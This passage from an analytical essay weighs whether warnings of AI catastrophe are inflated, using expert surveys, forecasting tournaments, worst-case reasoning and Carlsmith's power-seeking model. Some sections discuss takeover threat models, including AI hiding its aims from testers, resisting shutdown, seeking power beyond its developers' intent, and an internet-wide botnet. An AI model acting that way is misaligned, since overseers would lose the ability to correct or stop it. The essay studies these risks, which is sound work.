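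Yudkowsky's essay is a textbook attempt at securitization, with a threat to everyone's survival and a demand for airstrikes. Claim A is a harder case. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 American texts from government, technical organisations and the press, and distinguished threat language from risk language. Threat language names a direct danger, often an adversary, and justifies exceptional action. Risk language describes conditions that could lead to harm, and supports precautions and regulation. Two official documents show the difference. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which mentions China 696 times, about 11% of the passages they coded concerned militarization and 3% concerned regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were about 2% and 20%.

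They put claim A in the threat category because it mentions extinction and compares AI to nuclear war. They put the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of scientists' meetings, in the risk category, although one of these warns of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". This seems inconsistent. Claim A is 22 words long, uses the word "risk" twice, and mentions no adversary or exceptional measure. It also compares AI to pandemics, which are largely a matter for ordinary public health. The main difference is that the scientists also described the regulation they wanted.

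Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer risk language, which they think leads to steadier and more cooperative policy. Hobson and Corry (2023) are less comfortable with it in *Existential security*. Risks can be distant and uncertain, so a government that treats them as security matters could extend emergency measures almost anywhere. They also ask who gets to speak for "humanity", since a powerful group could pursue its own interests in that name. Both worries would apply even if the warnings about AI were correct.

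Researchers can also measure such language by counting words. *When danger strikes* (Choi, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) introduced a "threat dictionary". Gelfand and Choi (2023) explain that algorithms searched Twitter, Wikipedia and other websites for words that often appear near "threat", and produced a list of 240, including "attack", "looming" and "crisis". The team then looked for these words in 600 million pages of news from 1900 to 2020, and found that their use declined overall but surged during major wars. Adding one threat word to a tweet raised its expected number of retweets by 18%.

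The dictionary can't distinguish genuine danger from manufactured risks on its own, though Gelfand and Choi hope it will help. By their own account, its words fit threats of any size, from a deadly hurricane to a family quarrel, and the counts rise when a real disaster strikes. A high score for an essay on AI would show that the writer sounds alarmed, but judging whether the alarm is justified would take separate evidence about AI. *At war or saving lives?*, a study of Covid texts that used a similar list of security words, follows earlier research in treating such lists as best suited to tracking changes over time. For AI, that would mean following one speaker for several years rather than ranking Yudkowsky against Amodei.

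### Which charge a critic is making

| Diagnosis | Who starts the alarm | Who or what gets the blame | What ends it | Must the danger be exaggerated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat inflation | Elites | Usually a foreign enemy | Better evidence, sometimes only in hindsight | Yes |
| Moral panic | The press, officials, interest groups or the public | Folk devils | Attention moves on, though new laws may remain | Yes |
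| Technology panic | Worried adults, with help from politicians and the press | A new technology | A newer technology | For Thierer, yes; for Orben, no |
| Securitization | A speaker with authority | Anything that seems to threaten survival | The audience rejects the claim, or ordinary politics takes over | No |

For AI, threat inflation is the most useful of the four charges because it concerns the claims themselves and does not require a folk devil or worried parents. It also demands the most from critics, who have to show what a disinterested analyst would conclude. Securitization raises a fair question about emergency powers but does not settle how large the danger is.

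*'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026) shows why it helps to ask which charge a critic is making. Lind argues that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with any threats from AI, and that it makes more sense to regulate particular uses, such as those in medicine or defence, than AI as a whole. This is mainly an objection to hasty and sweeping laws. Someone who thought AI posed no danger would be unlikely to compare it to Covid, which killed millions of people, but a person can accept that the virus was deadly and still believe that governments overreacted to it.

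### "Earlier panics were wrong, so this one is too"

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls AI the latest in a series of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong". His list includes a 1964 forecast of famine, the population bomb, peak oil and, less seriously, the zombie apocalypse.

How Lewis chose the list matters more than its length. A list of only failed warnings can't show whether true warnings are rare or common. Lewis accepts in the same essay that nuclear weapons posed a real existential threat, and says that dismantling many of them has reduced it, but the list omits this correct warning about a technology. It does include a pundit's 2019 forecast of a pandemic with tens of millions of rapid deaths. Covid arrived within months and, by Lewis's figure, killed 7 million people in three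 years. The forecast was too high, but a government that had ignored it as a panic would have made a serious mistake.

The list could also never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because no one would be left to add it. The record is more informative about smaller disasters, such as the botnet in claim C, because people would have survived those and recorded them.

A fair list would still be useful. If someone gathered 20 comparable warnings without knowing how they turned out, and all 20 proved false, Laplace's rule of succession would put the chance that the next one is true at 1/(20 + 2), or about 4.5%. The rule assumes no other knowledge of the subject, so this figure is only a starting point. It would count against claim B, which needs a high probability, but not against claim A.

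Deciding which warnings are comparable would be the hard part. Orben's cases concern the effects of radio, comics and television on young people, which have little to do with whether people can control a machine more capable than they are. Orben does not conclude from these cases that new technologies are safe, and writes that for truly harmful ones "it is just a matter of time". She also takes up David Collingridge's argument that by the time a technology's harms are obvious, it is often too entrenched to change easily.

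*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* makes a more careful version of the argument. It points out that people saw portable cameras, and later drones, as threats to privacy before getting used to them, and suggests that some current concerns about AI may fade in the same way. They may, but the fading of a fear does not show that it was mistaken, because people also get used to real losses. Someone who no longer minds cameras everywhere may still have less privacy than before.

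### When the builders are alarmed

Unfamiliarity explains many technology panics. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* found that people who have personal experience with a new technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. But unfamiliarity doesn't explain the AI warnings from Hinton and Bengio, who helped invent the technology, or from Amodei and Altman, who sell it.

The fact that some of AI's builders are raising the alarm makes "technology panic" a weaker diagnosis, but it does not rule out threat inflation. The US Air Force knew a great deal about bombers and still overestimated the Soviet fleet. LeCun has the same credentials as Hinton and Bengio and reaches the opposite conclusion. Some of the builders may also have gone into AI because they already thought it dangerous, in which case their alarm is little evidence of what the work has taught them. That explanation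 is less convincing for Hinton, who had worked on deep learning long before he quit Google to warn about it.

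## Comparing the claims with what informed experts believe

Kaufmann's marker about plausible range is the hardest of the four to apply to AI. The benchmark should come from informed people without a stake, but most of the people who understand AI best build it, sell it, compete for grants to study it or campaign against it. There is also no base rate for human extinction, whereas an insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of earlier fires.

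Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing everyone at ">10% within the next decade". In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) argues that people should ignore such numbers, objecting that no data support Hubinger's figure and that it makes a wild claim sound scientific. Shendruk is right about the data, but a government that does nothing because the 10% is unsupported is acting as if the risk were small, and no data support that either. Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that policy decisions always rely on guesses about the future. Shendruk also misstates Hubinger's figure as a chance of destruction "by 2030", although a decade from 2026 ends in 2036.

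### Who could give a disinterested answer

University researchers seem like good candidates because many have no shares in an AI company, but they have professional habits that can also affect what they say. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes how academics came to prefer rigorous results to predictions after the field got a bad name by promising too much. An academic may therefore sound calm for reasons that have little to do with the evidence, just as someone who joined a safety nonprofit out of fear may sound alarmed.

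Professional forecasters have less at stake but usually know less about AI. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models a question from one of Grace's surveys. The models have no careers to protect, but companies with a stake trained them on human writing, some of it about these surveys. Their 10% estimate is therefore closer to a repetition of the experts' views than to an independent opinion.

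No group here is both well informed and disinterested, so the best that anyone can do is to compare several imperfect ones.

### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts, Grace's organisation, ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, it contacted about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues and paid $50 to those who answered. In total, 2,778 people took part, about 15% of those contacted. They estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some received a version limited to the next 100 years, and others a version about humans being unable to control AI. The median was 5% or 10%, depending on the version. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%.

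The 2024 round had 1,580 respondents. Alexander reports that over half gave at least 10%, and that 72% wanted AI safety research to be a higher priority.

A survey by a team at University College London (UCL) appears to show the opposite (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). In the summer of 2024, the team emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers, and it analysed 4,260 replies. The survey asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse and 8.8% for misinformation. Karanam, the team member who sorted most of the answers, wrote a summary titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answers that question with "Our survey suggests not".

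The two camps also dispute each other's response rates. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for their UCL survey, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%. Both figures are correct, because 7,595 people, or 7.6% of those invited, started the survey, but only 4.3% ended up in the analysis. The 15% that AI Impacts reports for its own survey also counts everyone who answered anything, so the fair comparison is with 7.6%. Both rates are low enough that the people who replied could differ from those who didn't.

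The results conflict less than they seem to, because the questions measure different things. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The UCL team also split the answers into 51 categories, so no single worry could score very high. "Alignment and control" got 4.0%, "safety" 1.6% and "disempowerment" 1.0%. Adding these to existential risk would give up to 10%, about the same as malicious use, although some of those answers were probably about milder problems.

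Still, the UCL result should make people suspicious of the high estimates. It would be odd for someone who truly expected a one-in-ten chance of extinction to name misinformation as their main worry. Many researchers may give such a number when asked for one without really believing it. The UCL respondents were also optimistic overall, with 87% saying that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. They could still have some fear of catastrophe, since Grace and colleagues found that people who expected good outcomes on balance still gave some weight to very bad ones.

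### How far wording and selection change the numbers

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea of extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues add that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk and treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future.

AI Impacts has good evidence against the suspicion that worried people were more likely to answer its survey. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 10.3% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about the subject little or very little gave the same median estimate, 5%, as everyone else.

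But if people who have barely considered the question give the same number as everyone else, the number may have little to do with expertise. It could be what an educated person answers to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

Stronger selection does change the answers a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject, using a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, their median answer was between 40% and 60%.

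Wording can matter even more. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, one group saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before giving answers in the form "1 in X". According to AI Impacts, their estimates of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once. It adds that a person who meant a tiny number would have typed 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that researchers who have thought hard about the subject give estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers. These are good reasons to doubt that AI researchers mean 1 in 20 million, but much weaker reasons to think that anyone can tell a 5% risk from a 1% risk. AI Impacts itself calls the forecasts rough estimates.

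*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that framing also affects questions unrelated to extinction. In the 2023 survey, researchers put a 50% chance on machines being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is made of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

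Sometimes the confusion arises when people report the results. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts, announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. After criticism, it corrected this in *Introducing LEAP*. The experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would say, in 2030, that events had most resembled the rapid scenario. An expert could predict that and still be nearly certain that progress would be slow, if they expected a minority of the panel to judge it differently.

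The AI Impacts question also doesn't measure belief in claim B (that everyone would probably die) separately, because it combines extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". AI Impacts concedes that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the answers.

### What trained forecasters say

Karger and colleagues' study was mainly a 2022 tournament that compared forecasts by "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions, with forecasts by specialists in each risk. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist at 3%. Both are below the AI Impacts medians, partly because this question covered only extinction, and only until 2100.

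The superforecasters are probably the closest to a disinterested group. But their accuracy on questions that resolve within a year or two may not extend to forecasts about 2100, and the tournament ended before ChatGPT came out.

The sceptics' evidence is generally dated. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (July 2025) accepted that the danger was real but called superintelligence remote, citing a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce general intelligence. It also said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary technician. By April 2026, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was beating human researchers 64% of the time at making research decisions. More capable AI is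 not necessarily deadly, but risk estimates that were low because such AI seemed far away are now out of date.

### Where the three claims fall

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates from well-known individuals. The table puts most of these beside the group medians, along with Hubinger's figure and one that Alexander reports for Kokotajlo. The individuals do not all define disaster the same way, so small differences between their estimates mean little. Even one person's figure can vary. Hinton appears here at 10–20%, but Alexander quotes him as saying 10% to 50%.

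| Who | Estimated chance of disaster from AI |
|---|---|
| LeCun | Below 0.01% |
| Median superforecaster, 2022 (extinction by 2100) | 0.38% |
| Median AI specialist, 2022 (extinction by 2100) | 3% |
| Median AI researcher, 2023 (extinction or disempowerment) | 5% or 10% |
| Hubinger (extinction within a decade) | Above 10% |
| Hinton | 10–20% |
| Bengio | 20% |
| Amodei | 10–25% |
| Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI | 46% |
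| Kokotajlo | About 80% |
| Hendrycks | Above 80% |
| Yudkowsky | Above 95% |
| Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist | 99.9% |

**Claim A**, the extinction statement, is well inside the range. Anyone whose risk estimate is at or above the median AI specialist's could readily sign it. A superforecaster who puts the risk at 0.38% might sign it too, since a 1-in-260 chance of everyone dying is not small. The UCL survey doesn't count against the statement, because O'Donovan and colleagues asked only for people's single greatest worry, and the statement calls AI risk one priority among others.

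**Claim B** is harder to compare with the surveys because it is conditional. Yudkowsky wrote about what would happen *if* someone built superintelligence under roughly present conditions, while the surveys asked about the overall chance of disaster. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that someone builds it that way and a 50% chance that it would then kill everyone. The overall risk is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, which is an ordinary survey answer, yet this researcher is close to agreeing with Yudkowsky. If the researcher instead thinks there is an 80% chance that someone builds it that way, an overall risk of 10% implies only a 12.5% chance that it would then kill everyone, which is far from "most likely".

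Few researchers seem to go as far as Yudkowsky on the overall risk. The mean answer to the general question in 2023 was 16.2%, which means fewer than a third of respondents can have given 50% or more. Claim B has some informed support. Christiano, who formerly helped run OpenAI's safety work, has also given a conditional estimate, a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. So the claim that death is the *most likely* result is at the high edge of informed opinion. Yudkowsky's further remark that this is "the obvious thing that would happen" goes beyond that edge, because something that most informed people doubt is not obvious. The 99.5% that he gave a reporter is more extreme still, and only Yampolskiy gives a similar figure.

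LeCun's figure has the same fault in the other direction. It is at least 38 times lower than the median among superforecasters, the most sceptical group. Anyone who says that Yudkowsky's 99.5% inflates the threat should, by the same standard, say that LeCun's estimate understates it. LeCun also has money at stake, like the company heads who warn about AI.

**Claim C** recommends slowing down, which was within the range of expert opinion by late 2026. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. However, we can infer little from the survey about Amodei's reasons for the recommendation.

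Those reasons are harder to check. One was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. In August 2025, experts and superforecasters gave an 8–20% chance that the growth rate of "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better methods), a key measure of AI progress, would triple by 2029. By May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. These forecasts concern different events, and Clark is Amodei's colleague, so they do not amount to a consensus.

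No comparable survey exists for Amodei's other worry, a swarm that could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. His claim is milder than what some of his peers were saying. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes Christiano that same month as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". But two alarming forecasts don't establish what informed experts believe, so the botnet claim should not be judged on this marker.

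### Whether the range is too wide to be useful

If every expert's estimate counts as plausible, the range runs from below 0.01% to 99.9% and no probability can fail the test. Kaufmann can't have meant that, since one person's extreme estimate doesn't make a number plausible to the rest. The medians of the tournament and the AI Impacts surveys give a narrower range, from about 0.4% to 10%, or a little above 10% if the 2024 answers were higher. Estimates of 20% or 30% are not far above that range, given how much the wording of a question alone can change people's answers.

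When informed people disagree this widely, a disinterested analyst would be unsure, so near-certainty in either direction is suspect. The marker therefore counts against Yudkowsky's 99.5% and LeCun's 0.01%, but against almost no estimate between them.

Because the test is lenient, passing it proves little, as the missile gap showed. A claim outside the range may also be right if the speaker has seen something that others have missed. The speaker's argument should then be strong enough to explain why most informed people are mistaken, and a survey cannot determine whether it is.

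### Why experts disagree

The Iraq claims were partly about facts that someone could check, such as the coating on a tube. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, find that the dispute over AI is mostly about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about present facts or values. They used a group of language models to break down what guests had said on Lex Fridman's interview podcast into separate premises. On existential risk, they found 106 pessimistic conclusions, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. They then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises on which each pair conflicted.

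LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about what AI can do today, and both think extinction would be unacceptable. They differ on how fast dangerous abilities will arrive, and on whether people would get a second chance after a mistake. LeCun expects progress to be gradual enough for people to find countermeasures. For example, he thinks everyone will have a personal AI assistant that blocks manipulative AI much as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving and rewriting themselves, and compares controlling them forever to building a perpetual motion machine. He argues that control would require hugely complex software with no bugs for a century or more, and that a single failure could be final.

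Podcast guests are not a fair sample of experts, and what people say in an interview may not be what convinced them. But the much broader UCL survey supports the same conclusion. About 5% of the researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people in all areas) was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as a worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Expectations about how capable AI will become seem to explain part of the difference, but they can't explain all of it, because the researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were also keener to develop AI as quickly as possible.

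This makes it less likely that the wide range comes from one side ignoring the evidence, as the Bush administration ignored the inspectors, but it doesn't make agreement any easier. Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project in which small groups of opposing experts spent months working through their differences and barely moved towards each other. New evidence may narrow the disagreement more than discussion does. The speed of AI progress over the next few years will provide evidence about LeCun's forecast of gradual progress. How well people contain incidents like the Hugging Face attacks will provide evidence about whether mistakes can be corrected, at least while the systems are still weak enough to stop.

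## Worst-case reasoning about AI catastrophe

Expert surveys can show that a claim is extreme, but not how the speaker arrived at it. The worst-case marker concerns the speaker's reasoning. Kaufmann calls a run of worst-case answers to unrelated questions "an unlikely output of disinterested analysis". Critics of AI warnings often make a simpler complaint, that advocates describe a possible catastrophe without addressing how likely it is. A speaker can make either mistake without the other, so the two mistakes need separate tests.

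### Arguing from what could happen

Possibilistic reasoning means arguing from what could happen, with little or no weight on how likely it is. Its best-known defender is the sociologist Lee Clarke. In *Worst Cases* (2005), he calls for more of it and complains that people have come to equate thinking in probabilities with reason itself. In *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, he points out that airline passengers know crashes are very rare but also know what happens if a plane gets into serious trouble at thirty thousand feet, and he thinks it reasonable to worry about both. He adds that nobody calls life insurance irrational, although the buyer will probably not die today.

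The insurance example works less well than Clarke thinks. Insurers base premiums on death rates, and a healthy 30-year-old would be foolish to pay a premium set as if death this year were certain. Clarke is more convincing about disasters whose odds can't be usefully estimated from history. His 2008 paper *Possibilistic thinking* argues that large disasters are too few and too irregular to give a meaningful distribution, and it recommends possibilistic reasoning as a complement to probability.

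The sociologist Frank Furedi answers Clarke directly in *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment*, arguing that people who keep asking what could go wrong soon treat it as likely, and then make policy by intuition. One of his examples is the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail at midnight on 31 December 1999 because their programs would read 2000 as 1900. The evangelist Morris Cerullo predicted that at that moment America "could be less than thirty minutes away from nuclear devastation". The bug is a poor example of a groundless fear, because the fault was real and programmers spent years repairing it. But Cerullo got from that fault to nuclear war without having to say how likely any step was.

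The best-known case in government dates from November 2001, when CIA officials told Vice President Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists shortly before the September 11 attacks. According to the account that journalist Ron Suskind read out on PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney replied that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a bomb, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response".

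A 1% chance of a terrorist nuclear bomb deserves a strong response, but it is a mistake to respond as if the chance were 100%. Suppose a government faces ten unrelated threats, each with a 1% chance of being real. Under Cheney's rule, it would act as if all ten were certain, even though there is a 90% chance that none of them is real. If it responds to each with a war, it will probably fight ten wars over threats that were not real.

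The rule also removes the reason to investigate. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, in the London Review of Books, Jeremy Waldron points out that few people who thought Iraq might have such weapons would have put the chance as low as 1%. They might have said one in three or one in five. Cheney's rule treats all these chances the same, so a government that followed it would have had little use for weapons inspectors.

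Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, gives a psychological explanation for worst-case reasoning. When a danger arouses strong emotions, people focus on how bad it would be and give too little weight to how likely it is. A cautious person might pay $100 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $900, but paying the same amount to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of that loss would suggest that the person is neglecting probability. Sunstein adds that people who neglect probability may also treat a real risk as if it didn't exist. Someone who dismisses a 5% chance of extinction as science fiction makes the same mistake as someone who assumes the worst.

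### When it makes sense to plan for the worst

Sunstein allows an exception for cases where nobody can assign probabilities. People might then do well to follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates the rule with two options. Option A will either earn you $100 or get you shot, and option B will get you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. B is the obvious choice if you know nothing about the odds, but A starts to look better if you learn that the chance of being shot is one in ten million.

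Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", but lists four situations in which it is attractive:

- The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
- The worst cases are highly improbable, but so bad that preventing them is still worth the cost on average.
- The odds have a "fat tail", meaning that very bad outcomes are more likely than merely bad ones.
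- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes at all.

In the first two situations, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may give the same answer as the rule, so the rule adds little. In the other two, the rule can lead to a different answer, and Sunstein warns of difficulties when removing the danger would be very expensive or would mean giving up very large gains.

An article in Lawfare calls AI a prime example of a technology that suits maximin, because the risk of catastrophe is more than trivial and hard to quantify. But regulators can still use experts' rough estimates of that risk, and applying maximin strictly might mean giving up large gains from AI, such as new medicines.

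Maximin also provides no way to choose between two options with the same worst case. The worst result of building superintelligence is that everyone dies. The airstrikes that Yudkowsky would use to enforce a ban could start a nuclear war, which at worst might also kill everyone. To choose between the two, a government has to estimate how likely each outcome is, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

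People who reason from worst cases often fail to consider the worst case for their own remedy. Kaufmann notes that the Bush administration assumed the worst about Saddam Hussein but said that the occupation of Iraq would be short and cheap. The Cato Institute's *Terrible Ifs* makes a similar criticism of American defence policy in general, arguing that officials use worst cases to justify spending while ignoring how probable those cases are, what the defences cost and which likelier dangers lose funding as a result.

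### Which kind of argument each claim makes

People who want action against a catastrophe usually argue in one of three ways:

- **"It could happen, so act."** The speaker gives no probability, and almost any probability would do. This is Cheney's argument.
- **"The chance is small, but the loss would be enormous."** For example, a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people is as bad, on average, as the certain loss of eight million.
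- **"It is likely."** The speaker says that the disaster will probably happen, at least under stated conditions.

The charge of possibilistic reasoning, or arguing from what could happen without considering how likely it is, applies only to the argument that catastrophe is possible and therefore requires action. Arguing from a small chance of catastrophe does use probability, though the argument is easy to abuse. If the loss includes everyone who might ever be born, even an invented chance of one in a billion can seem to outweigh every other concern. People who say that catastrophe is likely are also using probability, though their estimates may be badly wrong.

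Claim B (that superintelligence built under present conditions would probably kill everyone) is about what is likely. In the same passage of his *Time* essay, Yudkowsky says he does not mean "maybe possibly some remote chance". Critics who accuse him of dwelling on a remote possibility have therefore misread him. They need to argue that the probability is lower than he thinks, and most informed people think it is.

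Claim A, the extinction statement, is compatible with all three arguments. It calls for action against a terrible outcome without giving any odds, which resembles what Friedman describes in his Cato Institute chapter as "highlighting a dangerous possibility and omitting its probability". The charge therefore applies to the statement's wording, but not to signatories such as Hinton and Bengio, who have given their own estimates elsewhere. The statement was meant to unite people who disagreed about the odds, so it could hardly have included a number.

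Claim C, the call to slow down, is only partly open to the charge of worst-case reasoning. Amodei gave no probability for the botnet he feared, and a rough estimate would answer that criticism. But he was reasoning from an attack that had already happened, and his advice changed as the danger seemed to come closer. In 2023 he saw little point in slowing down, although people could already imagine a catastrophe. Someone who argued only from possibility would have wanted to slow down then too, so Amodei was evidently paying attention to likelihood.

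When speakers give no number, it helps to ask how low the probability would have to be to change their recommendation. Cheney's threshold was evidently below 1%.

### How suspicious is a run of worst answers?

The worst-case marker requires several questions, and its strength depends on whether those questions are related. Suppose that how dangerous something is depends on the answers to six questions, and that an unbiased analyst reaches the worst answer to each one time in five. The chance of reaching all six worst answers is (1/5)^6, or 1 in 15,625, if the questions are independent, but about one in five if a single common cause determines all six answers.

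Suppose one speaker in ten is an alarmist who gives the worst answer to every question, and the other nine are unbiased. A listener hears someone give the worst answer to six questions. The listener can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to calculate the chance that this person is an alarmist.

| How the six questions are related | Chance that an unbiased analyst gives six worst answers | Chance that the speaker is an alarmist |
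|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1 in 15,625 | 99.9% |
| Two unrelated groups of three, each with its own common cause | 1 in 25 | 74% |
| One common cause for all six | 1 in 5 | 36% |

The pattern is close to proof of bias if the questions are independent, but if they share one common cause, the speaker is more likely to be unbiased than not. The exact figures depend on invented numbers, but the gap between the top and bottom rows would remain large with most other numbers.

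People who expect a catastrophe from AI have usually given pessimistic answers to questions like these:

1. Will AI far surpass people at most kinds of thinking?
2. Will it have aims that its developers did not intend?
3. Will the developers fail to notice?
4. Will it be able to defeat attempts to stop it?
5. Will companies and governments fail to hold back?
6. Will the loss of control be permanent?

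The answer to question 1 affects several of the others. An AI that can outthink its testers is better able to hide its aims and resist being switched off, and people may get no second chance against it. So someone who expects AI to become vastly more capable than people has an honest reason to be pessimistic about questions 3, 4 and 6 as well. This explains much of the disagreement between Yampolskiy and LeCun.

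Questions 2 and 5 are more independent. A machine could be extremely capable and still do what its developers intended. Whether governments hold back depends on politics, and greater danger could make them more willing to act, as when Altman and Musk supported Amodei's call. A person who gives the worst answer to all six questions is therefore relying on at least three separate judgments, which is a reason to look closely at how they reached each one.

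Claim B depends on only four of the six pessimistic answers, because it is conditional on someone building superintelligence and so doesn't depend on questions 1 and 5. Three of the four follow largely from how capable the AI would be, and the other is that it would have the wrong aims. This is closest to the middle row of the table, which gives some reason for suspicion but is far from proof. The marker counts even less against Amodei. He expects rapid progress, but he also thinks that developers and governments can reduce the risk, and the disaster he described was an expensive botnet, not extinction. Claim A doesn't commit its signatories to any of the six answers, so the marker can't be applied to it.

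When several answers share a common cause, they are less likely to reflect bias, but the conclusion is also more fragile. The Air Force's bomber forecast failed because it rested on a single belief about Soviet aims. Similarly, most of Yudkowsky's other answers lose their support if AI does not become much more capable than people.

### Carlsmith's six premises

People can avoid assuming the worst at every step by giving each step its own probability. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2022) is the best-known attempt to do this for AI. Joe Carlsmith first wrote it in 2021 as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He considered AI systems that can make and carry out plans and that outperform people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, business and hacking. He estimated how likely these systems were to cause an existential catastrophe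 by 2070.

| Premise | Probability, if the earlier premises are true | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
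| This goes so far that nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's initial estimate was about 5%. A year later he raised it to more than 10%, according to *Power Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a summary of his report.

Carlsmith's probabilities can be multiplied even though the six premises are not independent, because each probability already assumes that the earlier premises are true. He also did not choose the worst answer each time. He thought two of the premises were more likely to be false than true, even if all the earlier ones held.

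AI has advanced so quickly since 2021 that the figures for the first two premises now look dated. Even if both premises were certain, the other four figures would give an overall probability of about 10%. Anyone whose estimate is far above 10% must therefore also disagree with Carlsmith about the later premises, which concern how hard AI is to control and whether people could recover from a failure.

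The total depends far more on the figures chosen than on the multiplication. Among the report's reviewers, Soares put the risk above 77%, while the philosopher David Thorstad put it at 0.00002%, or one in five million.

Thorstad, who later criticised Carlsmith's report in a series of essays called *Exaggerating the Risks*, thinks it gives too little reason to expect dangerous power-seeking. Power would be useful for many goals, but it doesn't follow that an AI would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Most employees would find more money useful, but very few rob their employers. This is a fair objection to inferring that an AI will seek power just because power would be useful to it. It is much less clear that the objection justifies a figure as low as one in five million, which requires great confidence about how unfamiliar systems will behave.

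Soares makes the opposite objection. He thinks splitting a disaster into many steps makes it look too unlikely, which Yudkowsky calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". People hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100%, so every extra step lowers the total. They also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened, and they leave out other routes to the same result. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. At 50% each, Trump's chance came to about 2%. Trump won, and his early successes made success at the later stages much more likely than 50%.

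A single success does not prove that 2% was wrong, but the general objection is sound. The same method can also produce a high estimate of risk. Suppose that six things must all go right for people to survive superintelligence, and that each has an 80% chance if the earlier ones have gone right. The chance of survival is 26%, and the chance of catastrophe is 74%. Authors therefore tend to get a lower risk when they list the steps to disaster than when they list the steps to safety. Doing the calculation both ways is a useful check, because the two answers should agree.

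### AI 2027 and the use of stories

Detailed stories tend to raise people's estimates of how likely an event is. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would both invade Poland and break off relations with the United States. The added detail made the event easier to imagine, and the second group gave the higher probability, even though an invasion followed by a breakdown can't be more likely than a breakdown for any reason.

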